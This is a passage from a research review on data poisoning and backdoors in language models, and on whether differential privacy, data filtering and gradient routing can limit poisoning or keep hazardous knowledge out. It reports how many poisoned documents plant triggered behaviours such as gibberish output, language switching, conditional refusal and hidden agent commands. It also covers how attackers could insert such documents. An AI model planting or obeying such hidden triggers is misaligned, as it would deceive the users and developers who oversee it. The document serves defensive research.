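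The threshold for this attack therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents. In the two largest models, the triggered text began to deteriorate after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 percent, but success depended mainly on the total number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. When they put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

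Clean text may fail to dilute a backdoor because it almost never contains the trigger, so almost nothing in it counteracts the poisoned documents. Larger models also learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text they train on.

### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open assistant model, on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80 percent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

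In the formulas that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results, a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by three to five.

Training settings matter much more. With 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo from 90 to 20. Private training changes the size and direction of every update, so the figure of 250 documents may not apply to it.

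### Clean training afterwards

Backdoors can fade if training continues on clean data. In the Pythia experiments, attack success started near 100 percent and fell slowly over at least 1,700 clean steps. How fast it fell depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in, but Souly and colleagues could not determine why. In one run, a backdoor from only five fully poisoned batches weakened quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and it still worked some of the time when training ended. Meanwhile, the model stopped reacting to phrases that resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to find.

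When poisoned examples came only at the beginning of fine-tuning, the attack success rate was close to zero after 100,000 clean examples. Training that contradicted the backdoor weakened it faster. When Souly and colleagues taught a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer German questions in English, 100 examples brought the success rate below 30 percent. In Pythia, similar training on 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero.

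A developer who does not know what a backdoor does cannot write such examples on purpose, but ordinary safety training might include some that happen to work. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

### Harder behaviours in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained each model on clean data to work as an agent that issues commands to a computer. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts.

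| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Prompts on which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 250 | 0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |

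(The 4-billion-parameter run with 250 documents used a different kind of trigger from the other runs.)

Each row of the table is a single run, and results varied a lot between runs. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model gave success rates from 3.8 to 20 percent. The table is therefore not enough to determine whether the number of documents needed is constant for this behaviour, but it suggests that 250 are too few.

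The documents were also much shorter. The poisoning rates that Hu and colleagues give imply about 200 tokens per document, compared with an average of 1,680 in the gibberish experiment. Their 2,500 documents therefore contained roughly as many tokens in total as the earlier 250, and with them the attack worked on 1.4 percent of prompts.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports on 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden action in a 4-billion-parameter agent. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when poison made up almost half of the data, and success became common with about 1,000 or more. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share, which agrees with Souly and colleagues. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, much less than in the earlier fine-tuning tests.

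Evidence on how model size affects vulnerability to poisoning is mixed. When Hu and colleagues trained all three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison, larger models were more vulnerable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a competitor. After clean instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent. Both results could be right, because a preference and a triggered command are very different behaviours.

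### Why a fixed number suits a limit on influence

A privacy guarantee covers a fixed number of units, regardless of the dataset's size. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1 percent of the data, the guarantee would be useless as a defence. For VaultGemma, which was trained on about 13 billion sequences, that would be 13 million sequences, far more than the guarantee covers.

If an attacker needs the same number of poisoned documents however large the dataset is, more data can help the defender. It allows a smaller epsilon at the same accuracy, so the privacy guarantee could in principle become strong enough to cover that many documents. In ordinary training, more data seems to help only the attacker, who has more places to put 250 documents.

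The damage from some kinds of poisoning does depend on the poisoned share of the data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore needs more poison when there is more clean text. A guarantee that covers only a few units does not protect against poisoning on that scale, but a developer would probably notice the damage.

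### The limit for VaultGemma

VaultGemma's guarantee has an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and its unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose that training on clean data never produces a particular backdoor. The first part of the group privacy formula, which multiplies the probability on clean data, is then zero. Only the delta term remains, so after k poisoned sequences the probability of the backdoor is at most

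δ · (e^(2k) − 1)/(e² − 1).

Each additional sequence raises this limit by a factor of about 7.4.

| Poisoned sequences | Highest probability of the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00004% |
| 8 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 11 | 6% |
| 12 | 46% |
| 13 or more | no limit |

The 0.8 percent figure assumes that clean training has practically zero probability of producing the backdoor. If clean training produced it just once in a billion runs, ten poisoned sequences could raise that probability to 49 percent. The assumption seems reasonable for an arbitrary trigger that produces gibberish.

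The 250 documents in the experiment contain about 420,000 tokens (another model's tokenizer would give a somewhat different number), enough to fill at least 410 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In practice they would affect more. They would reach about 660 if a developer joined all its documents end to end and cut the result every 1,024 tokens, because many sequences would then contain both poison and other text. The guarantee runs out at 12 sequences, so it falls short by a factor of more than 30.

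Even 100 poisoned documents, which were too few for the attack to work, would fill 164 sequences. So against this attack, VaultGemma's guarantee covers only amounts of poison far smaller than those ordinary training already resisted. The guarantee could be more useful against attacks that need only a few sequences, like the single poisoned examples that fooled some of the small classifiers.

Epsilon would have to be 0.04, or 50 times stricter, to limit the probability of a backdoor from 410 sequences to about 4 percent with the same delta. In the scaling laws of McKenna and colleagues, ten times as much data made up for a sixteenfold cut in epsilon. By crude extrapolation, matching VaultGemma's performance at an epsilon of 0.04 would take at least 25 times as much data, or more than 300 trillion tokens.

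Partition aggregation would be no easier. To certify an answer against 250 inserted documents, a developer would need at least 500 models, each trained on a separate part of the text. With exactly 500, each part would be a five-hundredth of the text, and all the models would have to agree on the answer.

### Beyond the guarantee

The guarantee stops at 12 sequences, but an attack with 13, or with 410, might still fail. Tighter accounting might extend the guarantee to dozens of sequences.

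The privacy guarantee probably could not extend to 410 poisoned sequences. Each sequence took part in about four training steps and could contribute at most one clipping length each time. If all 410 pushed in the same direction, they would contribute about 1,600 clipping lengths over the run. In any one direction, the noise from 100,000 steps adds up to a standard deviation of about 190 clipping lengths. If we ignore changes in the learning rate, these sequences could therefore outweigh the noise by a factor of eight.

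Real poisoned documents would be less coordinated, because each contains different gibberish and their gradients would point only partly in the same direction. Clipping might weaken the attack further, since random tokens are hard to predict and probably produce longer gradients than ordinary text.

In experiments on small classifiers, private training blocked hundreds of poisoned photographs in one test but only weakened the backdoors in BERT.

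Souly and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Graf and colleagues all pretrained their models without differential privacy. Hu and colleagues clipped gradients, but not separately for each example. The three groups' results therefore cannot show how many documents it would take to plant a backdoor in a model like VaultGemma.

Researchers could test this directly by trying the gibberish attack on a private model and on an ordinary one trained to the same loss. A small model would be enough, since the attack has already worked on one with 600 million parameters.

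### Counting documents, people or websites

The same attack can count as hundreds of changes or as one, depending on the unit of protection.

| Unit | Units changed by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|
| Sequence of 1,024 tokens | at least 410 |
| Document | 250 |
| User account | 1 to 250 |
| Website | 1 to 250 |

If a guarantee with VaultGemma's epsilon and delta applied to user accounts, someone who posted all 250 documents from one account would have almost no chance of planting the backdoor. With ten accounts, the chance would still be at most 0.8 percent. An attacker could open more accounts, so this approach works best where accounts are hard to obtain.

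A guarantee for whole documents would remove one easy way around a limit. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could get one poisoned page into the training data could make the page longer. A page of 50,000 tokens would fill about 49 of VaultGemma's sequences but still be one document.

However, larger units reduce accuracy more at the same epsilon. They also require the developer to know which texts belong together, and much of the text on the web can't be reliably attributed to an author. Treating each website as a unit would limit good sources as strictly as bad ones. All of Wikipedia could then change the sum of the gradients at each step by no more than a website with a single sentence could.

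### Private fine-tuning as a defence

Private fine-tuning is much more practical than private pretraining, but its formal guarantee does not cover more examples. In the tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed. With an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 10⁻⁵, which is a typical delta for small datasets, group privacy covers at most six examples.

Two studies of the theft of fine-tuning data measured what DP-SGD does in practice. Theft differs from poisoning, but a defence against either has to keep a model from learning too much from individual examples. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 mathematics problems. Their extraction score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the recovered text matches the beginning of a real training question.

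| Epsilon | Extraction score | Accuracy on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| No private training | 50.9 | 14.0% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.2% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.2% |
| 16 | 1.1 | 1.8% |
| 50 | 1.2 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 1.3 | 4.6% |

Private training almost completely prevented extraction, but the private models solved between 6 and 23 of 500 test problems, compared with 70 for the ordinary model. Private training also took about 1.5 times as much time and memory as ordinary training.

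The formal guarantee is too weak to explain the protection at the bottom of the table. With an epsilon of 100, it allows one example to multiply the probability of an outcome by more than 10⁴³, yet the extraction score was only 1.3. The models apparently learned very little from the 5,000 problems, either about particular questions or about how to do mathematics. A developer could also prevent the theft by not fine-tuning at all, and might not lose much more accuracy. A larger dataset might give a better result, because the noise would have less effect.

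Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a similar trade-off in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*. With an epsilon of 4, DP-SGD reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the model lost more than half of what it had gained from fine-tuning. They add that this protection depends on the model code being trustworthy, because malicious code could turn off the private training.

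Both studies show that DP-SGD can stop a model from leaking its fine-tuning data. Neither compared the private models with ordinary ones that had learned equally little, so they don't show that DP-SGD does this more efficiently than shorter training would.

### Who could insert how much

According to Anthropic, the main obstacle for attackers has always been getting any chosen document into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed. How hard that is depends on the attacker.

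Many websites let the public add text. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text in a public comment would end up in a language model's training data. Of the web pages they sampled, 3.4 percent had comments. Text extraction preserved 72 percent of the comments they inserted in a simulation, and standard filters kept 5.5 percent of the remaining pages. At these rates, about 0.13 percent of attempts would get poisoned text into the training data, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to insert 250 documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting.

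This estimate may overstate what an attacker could do. It assumes that anyone can post on every page with comments, although some sites require an account. The inserted comments also averaged fewer than 38 words, so 250 of them would contain only about 3 percent as much poison as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment and might not have the same effect.

People who control or edit an important source have a better chance of getting poisoned text into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of the text developers take from Wikipedia. Outside contractors who write fine-tuning data could add poisoned examples directly, and fewer than a hundred may be enough. Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how feasible this route is.

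An employee with access to the training data could, without relying on luck, add thousands of poisoned documents, repeat them, or place them late in training so that the model trains on fewer clean documents afterward. Group privacy gives no useful limit on the influence of that many documents. The employee might also be able to change the training program, and the guarantee does not hold if the program skips the clipping or adds too little noise.

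Forethought, a research organisation, considered insiders of this kind in January 2026. It was concerned about hidden loyalties, where a model secretly serves the interests of a particular person or group. It proposed tracking and auditing training data, and did not include private training among its research directions. That emphasis makes sense for insiders, because records of who added or changed each piece of data can still help when many documents are poisoned.

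Data tracking could also make private training more useful against poisoning by contractors and other outside suppliers. A developer who knows where each document came from can treat everything from one supplier as a single unit. 250 documents from one contractor would then count as one change instead of 250, as long as the contractor could not falsify the records.

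## Keeping hazardous facts out of a model

A uniform limit on influence could work better against hazardous facts than against poisoning. An attacker can keep adding poisoned documents until a privacy guarantee is too weak to limit their combined influence. Nobody is repeating hazardous facts to get around the limit, and some may appear only once or twice on the web. But if a developer can find the dangerous text, it is simpler to delete it before training.

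### What VaultGemma reproduces

The closest evidence on private training concerns memorization, a model's ability to reproduce a training text when prompted with its beginning. *VaultGemma* describes a test in which Google drew about a million samples from across the model's training sources, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and compared the next 50 tokens it wrote with the original. VaultGemma reproduced none of them, even when Google allowed differences of up to 10 percent, while every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some. With no matches in about a million samples, the true rate for text chosen this way is probably below about three in a million.

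Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, objected that a random sample consists mostly of text that occurs once, which even ordinary models almost never reproduce. They took 14,460 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each passage was about 100 tokens long and appeared at least five times in the Pile, and its first half was always followed by the same second half. They left out passages that were merely repetitive.

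| Model | Parameters | Reproduced exactly | Reproduced with under 10% difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 1 billion | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 billion | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 7 billion | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five attempts per passage, the exact memorization rate rose to 9.8 percent for VaultGemma and 13.6 percent for Gemma 2. So on repeated text, VaultGemma, the private model, memorized about 30 percent less than Gemma 2. Some of that difference may be because Gemma 2 is larger, and larger models memorize more.

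Both results are consistent with the guarantee, because it applies to each copy of a sequence separately. If the passages were impossible to guess and each appeared in exactly five of VaultGemma's sequences, the guarantee would allow less than a 1 percent chance that the model reproduced any of the 14,460. If each appeared in ten sequences, the guarantee would allow the model to reproduce about 120 passages on average. VaultGemma reproduced about 1,100, so many of the passages must have appeared in more than ten sequences or been predictable.

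Both explanations are plausible. Text that appears five times in the Pile may appear far more often in VaultGemma's training data, especially since Google repeated some documents. One of the reproduced passages contained a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 random-looking characters. VaultGemma produced the second half correctly, which is practically impossible to do by guessing.

Other matches may not come from memorization. In *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of Gemma 2's design with different amounts of noise. A small amount of noise removed most of the memorization and hardly affected the loss. A few matches remained even at higher noise levels, and most of these were predictable, such as "12345" followed by "6789".

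VaultGemma's training data are not public, so Diwan and colleagues could count copies of passages only in the Pile. Some of those passages may not have been in VaultGemma's data. Only Google could work out how many copies of a passage it takes for the model to start memorizing it.

### From passages to facts

A model can learn a fact without memorizing any particular wording, so pages that state it in different words all add to the fact's influence. A fact is also easier to guess than 50 exact tokens. For a question with 100,000 equally likely answers, a guarantee with ε = 2 practically rules out learning the fact from one training sequence. If five sequences state the fact, the guarantee allows up to a 22 percent chance of a correct answer, and if six do, it provides no useful limit.

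These are upper limits, and a private model may learn much less from five sequences. But it can learn a fact that appears in hundreds of documents, as VaultGemma's correct answers to trivia questions show. Private training would probably keep out a detail from one obscure forum post, but not reliably one that reviews, textbooks and lecture notes have copied from the original paper.

Much hazardous knowledge may consist of many facts rather than one. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, point out that general biology includes much of what someone would need to build a biological weapon, so a model might learn enough from ordinary sources. Limiting each document's influence cannot prevent this, because each document contributes only a little.

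Deleting every document about a hazardous subject may not keep a model from learning it if fragments of the subject are scattered through documents about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 accidentally learned basic French from English training documents that occasionally quoted a few words of it.

### Protecting a secret instead of a sequence

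A developer could instead make the fact the unit of protection. Ganesh and colleagues propose such a guarantee for a company that trains a model on its own files. Their example is a trading firm that wants a coding assistant for all its staff that won't reveal one team's trading algorithm to another.

The guarantee is based on comparing datasets that differ only in the content of one secret, wherever that secret appears. If 300 files contain the secret, changing it in all 300 counts as one change. The guarantee limits how well anyone can guess the secret from the model. For each secret, the developer chooses two numbers: the highest probability of a correct guess before training, and the highest probability the developer will accept afterwards.

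This is weaker than ordinary differential privacy. It does not hide which files contain a secret, and it permits some leakage as long as nobody can reconstruct the whole secret. It also lets the developer protect some secrets more strictly than others.

A secret that appears in many files would normally require a lot of noise. Ganesh and colleagues reduce the noise by giving every training example a weight between 0 and 1 and limiting the total weight of the examples that contain each secret. An optimization program maximizes the total weight of all examples within those limits. If the limit for a secret is 20 and 300 files contain it, training could draw each of those files one fifteenth as often as usual. The method then calculates the least noise that meets every target and runs DP-SGD.

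They tested the method by training a very small language model on scientific abstracts. The "secrets" were 100,000 rare words, most of which appeared in 50 to 100 abstracts. The targets allowed the probability of a correct guess to rise from one in ten billion to between one in 5,000 and one in 1,000. Compared with DP-SGD on all the data, weighting the examples cut the necessary noise by a factor of about eight and lowered the test loss by about 7.5 percent. They calculated the noise as if they had ten times as much data, to imitate a larger project.

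To use this guarantee against hazardous facts, a developer would need to list the facts, list the documents that contain each one, and define what counts as changing only the fact, all before training. Ganesh and colleagues call this "perhaps the most challenging part" of using their definition, and they did not test any way of doing it. The guarantee does not cover documents missing from the list. It also gives little protection for a fact that someone could infer from ordinary chemistry, because the probability of a correct guess is already high.

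A developer who has these lists could delete the documents instead. Documents with hazardous facts are a small share of a pretraining dataset, so deleting them usually harms the model less than adding noise to everything. The secret-level guarantee is more attractive for the trading firm, because a large share of its files may contain something sensitive and deleting them would leave little to learn from.

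### Deleting the text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested deletion on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They wanted models that knew little about biological threats but were otherwise normal, and they built a filter with two stages:

1. A language model had extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. The filter searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92 percent of the pretraining data.
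2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the remaining documents and decided which ones to delete.

The stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the keyword search flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 percent of those in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The looser version used the classifier only in the final phase, where it cut deletions to 5.0 percent of documents. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones trained twice on slightly more of the remaining text.

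O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with the biology questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). These are multiple-choice and cover knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. The benchmark's creators withheld 122 other questions as too sensitive to publish. Two language models scored about as well on those as on the public ones, both before and after an attempt to remove knowledge of the subject from them, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones.

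However, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing at random. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, though not as low as models treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of dangerous text. The filtered models showed no noticeable loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

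Anyone who has a model's parameters can try to train the missing knowledge back in. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on documents about biological threats for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models resisted the attack throughout, while earlier safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, one of the safeguards added after training, but did not affect the filtered models.

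O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training text. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to collect.

The filter didn't help when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models the abstract that contained each answer. The filtered models did well because they could find the answers in the abstracts, even though they hadn't learned the facts in training. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, and a filtered model with circuit breaking resisted most attacks better than a model with either defence alone. No combination of defences held up when an attacker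 fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with each question.

How much this failure matters depends on who has the text. Someone who already has the right document can read it without a model's help, although a model might explain it or combine it with other documents. The failure can even be useful when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can give trusted researchers a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else.

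These models were weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50 percent on the original WMDP biology questions, and they did not train any of the models to follow instructions. A model that reasons well might work out more of the missing knowledge from what remains.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Document filters delete a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were relevant.

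Rathi and Radford tried to lose less useful knowledge by filtering individual tokens. Their classifier marks the tokens about an unwanted subject, and training either skips those tokens or replaces them with a blank. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology.

The largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters. When medical tokens in its training data were replaced with blanks, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology and no worse in less closely related subjects. They were also easier to train to refuse medical questions than an unfiltered model, apparently because they could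 distinguish unfamiliar material from familiar material.

The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting more text, but the model then gets worse at everything else. The classifier looks for tokens about the subject, so it may also miss text that teaches a model a dangerous skill without mentioning the subject.

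### Confining the knowledge to a removable part

Cloud and colleagues suggested gradient routing as a way to reduce the harm from hazardous text that developers fail to flag. In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. Gradient routing blocks part of the gradient for flagged text, so that this text changes only a region of the network that the developer has set aside. The developer deletes that region after training.

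A developer who can flag text for routing could also delete it, so routing is worthwhile only if it also limits the effect of hazardous text that nobody flagged. Cloud and colleagues argue that it does, through an effect they call absorption. Once the set-aside region has learned virology from flagged text, it also helps the model predict virology text that the filter missed. This makes the model's errors on the missed text smaller, which shrinks the gradients, so the rest of the network learns less virology from it.

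They tried this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters by routing 20 common tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "bacteria". They deleted the region, repaired the general damage with a little ordinary training, and then retrained the model on two documents about biological threats. Its loss on such documents was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 on ordinary web text. When they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, the increase was 0.171, so the region had learned more than how to predict those tokens.

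This is evidence of absorption, but the amount of knowledge removed was modest. An increase of 0.182 means the model was choosing among about 20 percent more equally likely tokens at each step. On ordinary text, the increase was about 3 percent.

Shilov and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It treats text in three ways:

- Flagged text updates only the set-aside parameters.
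- Text that is clearly harmless trains the model with those parameters switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
- Uncertain text trains the whole network normally.

To measure how much knowledge leaks into the rest of the network, researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. In one test they left 20 percent of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unflagged. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The unflagged text therefore had less than 1 percent of its normal effect, whereas with filtering it would have had its full effect. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the models tested ranged only from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

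Spanish is easy to tell from English, so Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They used Wikipedia's topic labels, which miss the biology in articles about medicine or the environment. At the same level of general performance, masking left the model worse at biology than deleting the biology articles did, even when the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment were deleted too.

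| Method | Biology text needed to relearn the subject |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after ordinary training | 13 million tokens |
| Deleting biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Deleting biology and related articles | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Masking slowed general learning by an amount equivalent to 5 or 6 percent of the training compute (the paper gives both figures).

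A model can have a separate removable part for each subject that needs its own level of access. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. This method can produce five versions of the model from one training run, while filtering the data would take five runs. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had about the same effect as never training on its subject.

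They also removed half of the labels from the training data of an 800-million-parameter model. With filtering, the model was as good at the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through training. With modules, the figure was 60 percent. Modules were clearly better, but a model at that stage may still contain a lot of knowledge.

These tests measure how well a model predicts text about a subject, and none of them shows that routing removes a dangerous ability. The two later papers acknowledge that this measure may not capture everything that matters. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would last through the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Deleting a module also cannot stop a model from using a document in its prompt.

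### Comparing the approaches

| | Private training | Deleting flagged text | Routing flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must identify | nothing | dangerous text | dangerous text |
| Effect of a missed document | small, like that of any other document | full | reduced in small models |
| Effect of flagging harmless text | does not apply | the model never learns from it | most of what it teaches goes with the deleted part |
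| Extra computation | very large | under 1% in *Deep Ignorance* | 5–6% in the Wikipedia test |
| Useful knowledge lost | rare facts on every subject | subjects close to the dangerous one | subjects close to the dangerous one |

For a subject that a developer can describe, such as biological threats, deleting the material from the training data is a much better tradeoff than private training. VaultGemma, which was trained privately, lost a large part of its general knowledge and could still have learned any dangerous fact that was common enough in its data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lost most of their knowledge of one subject and little else. Private training is better only for rare facts that nobody thought to look for.

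Filtering and private training could work together. If 50 documents state a fact and a filter catches 98 percent of them, one is left on average, and private training limits the influence of a single document very well. This arithmetic assumes that the filter's mistakes are unrelated, but a filter built on English keywords might miss every document that states the fact in another language. Google filtered unsafe material out of VaultGemma's data before the private training, using the same methods as for Gemma 2, but *VaultGemma* does not report how much dangerous text got through.

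Researchers disagree about whether filtering will work for larger models. Shilov and colleagues cite the finding that a poisoning attack needed about 250 documents at every model size. If models can also learn dangerous facts from a fixed number of documents, a filter that misses a fixed share of dangerous documents gets less effective as datasets grow, because it misses more of them. Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues, found that filtering became more effective with scale.

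These findings may not conflict. The scaling experiments measure a model's average performance on a whole subject, and one fact learned from a few pages the filter missed would barely change that average. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

### The missing measurement

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of hazardous knowledge in a model trained with differential privacy. A first attempt would take little effort, since anyone can download VaultGemma and give it the WMDP questions. But a low score would be hard to interpret. VaultGemma barely beats guessing on the harder school science questions, so it might fail the WMDP questions because it doesn't know basic biology.

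A better experiment would use invented facts that are harmless and impossible to guess. Researchers could label some of the facts as hazardous and the rest as useful, then insert each one, in varied wording, into between one and several hundred documents. They would then train a private model, an ordinary model that reaches the same loss, and a model trained on data from a filter with a known error rate. Testing all three on both kinds of fact would show how many documents a private model needs to learn a hazardous fact, and how many equally rare useful facts it fails to learn.
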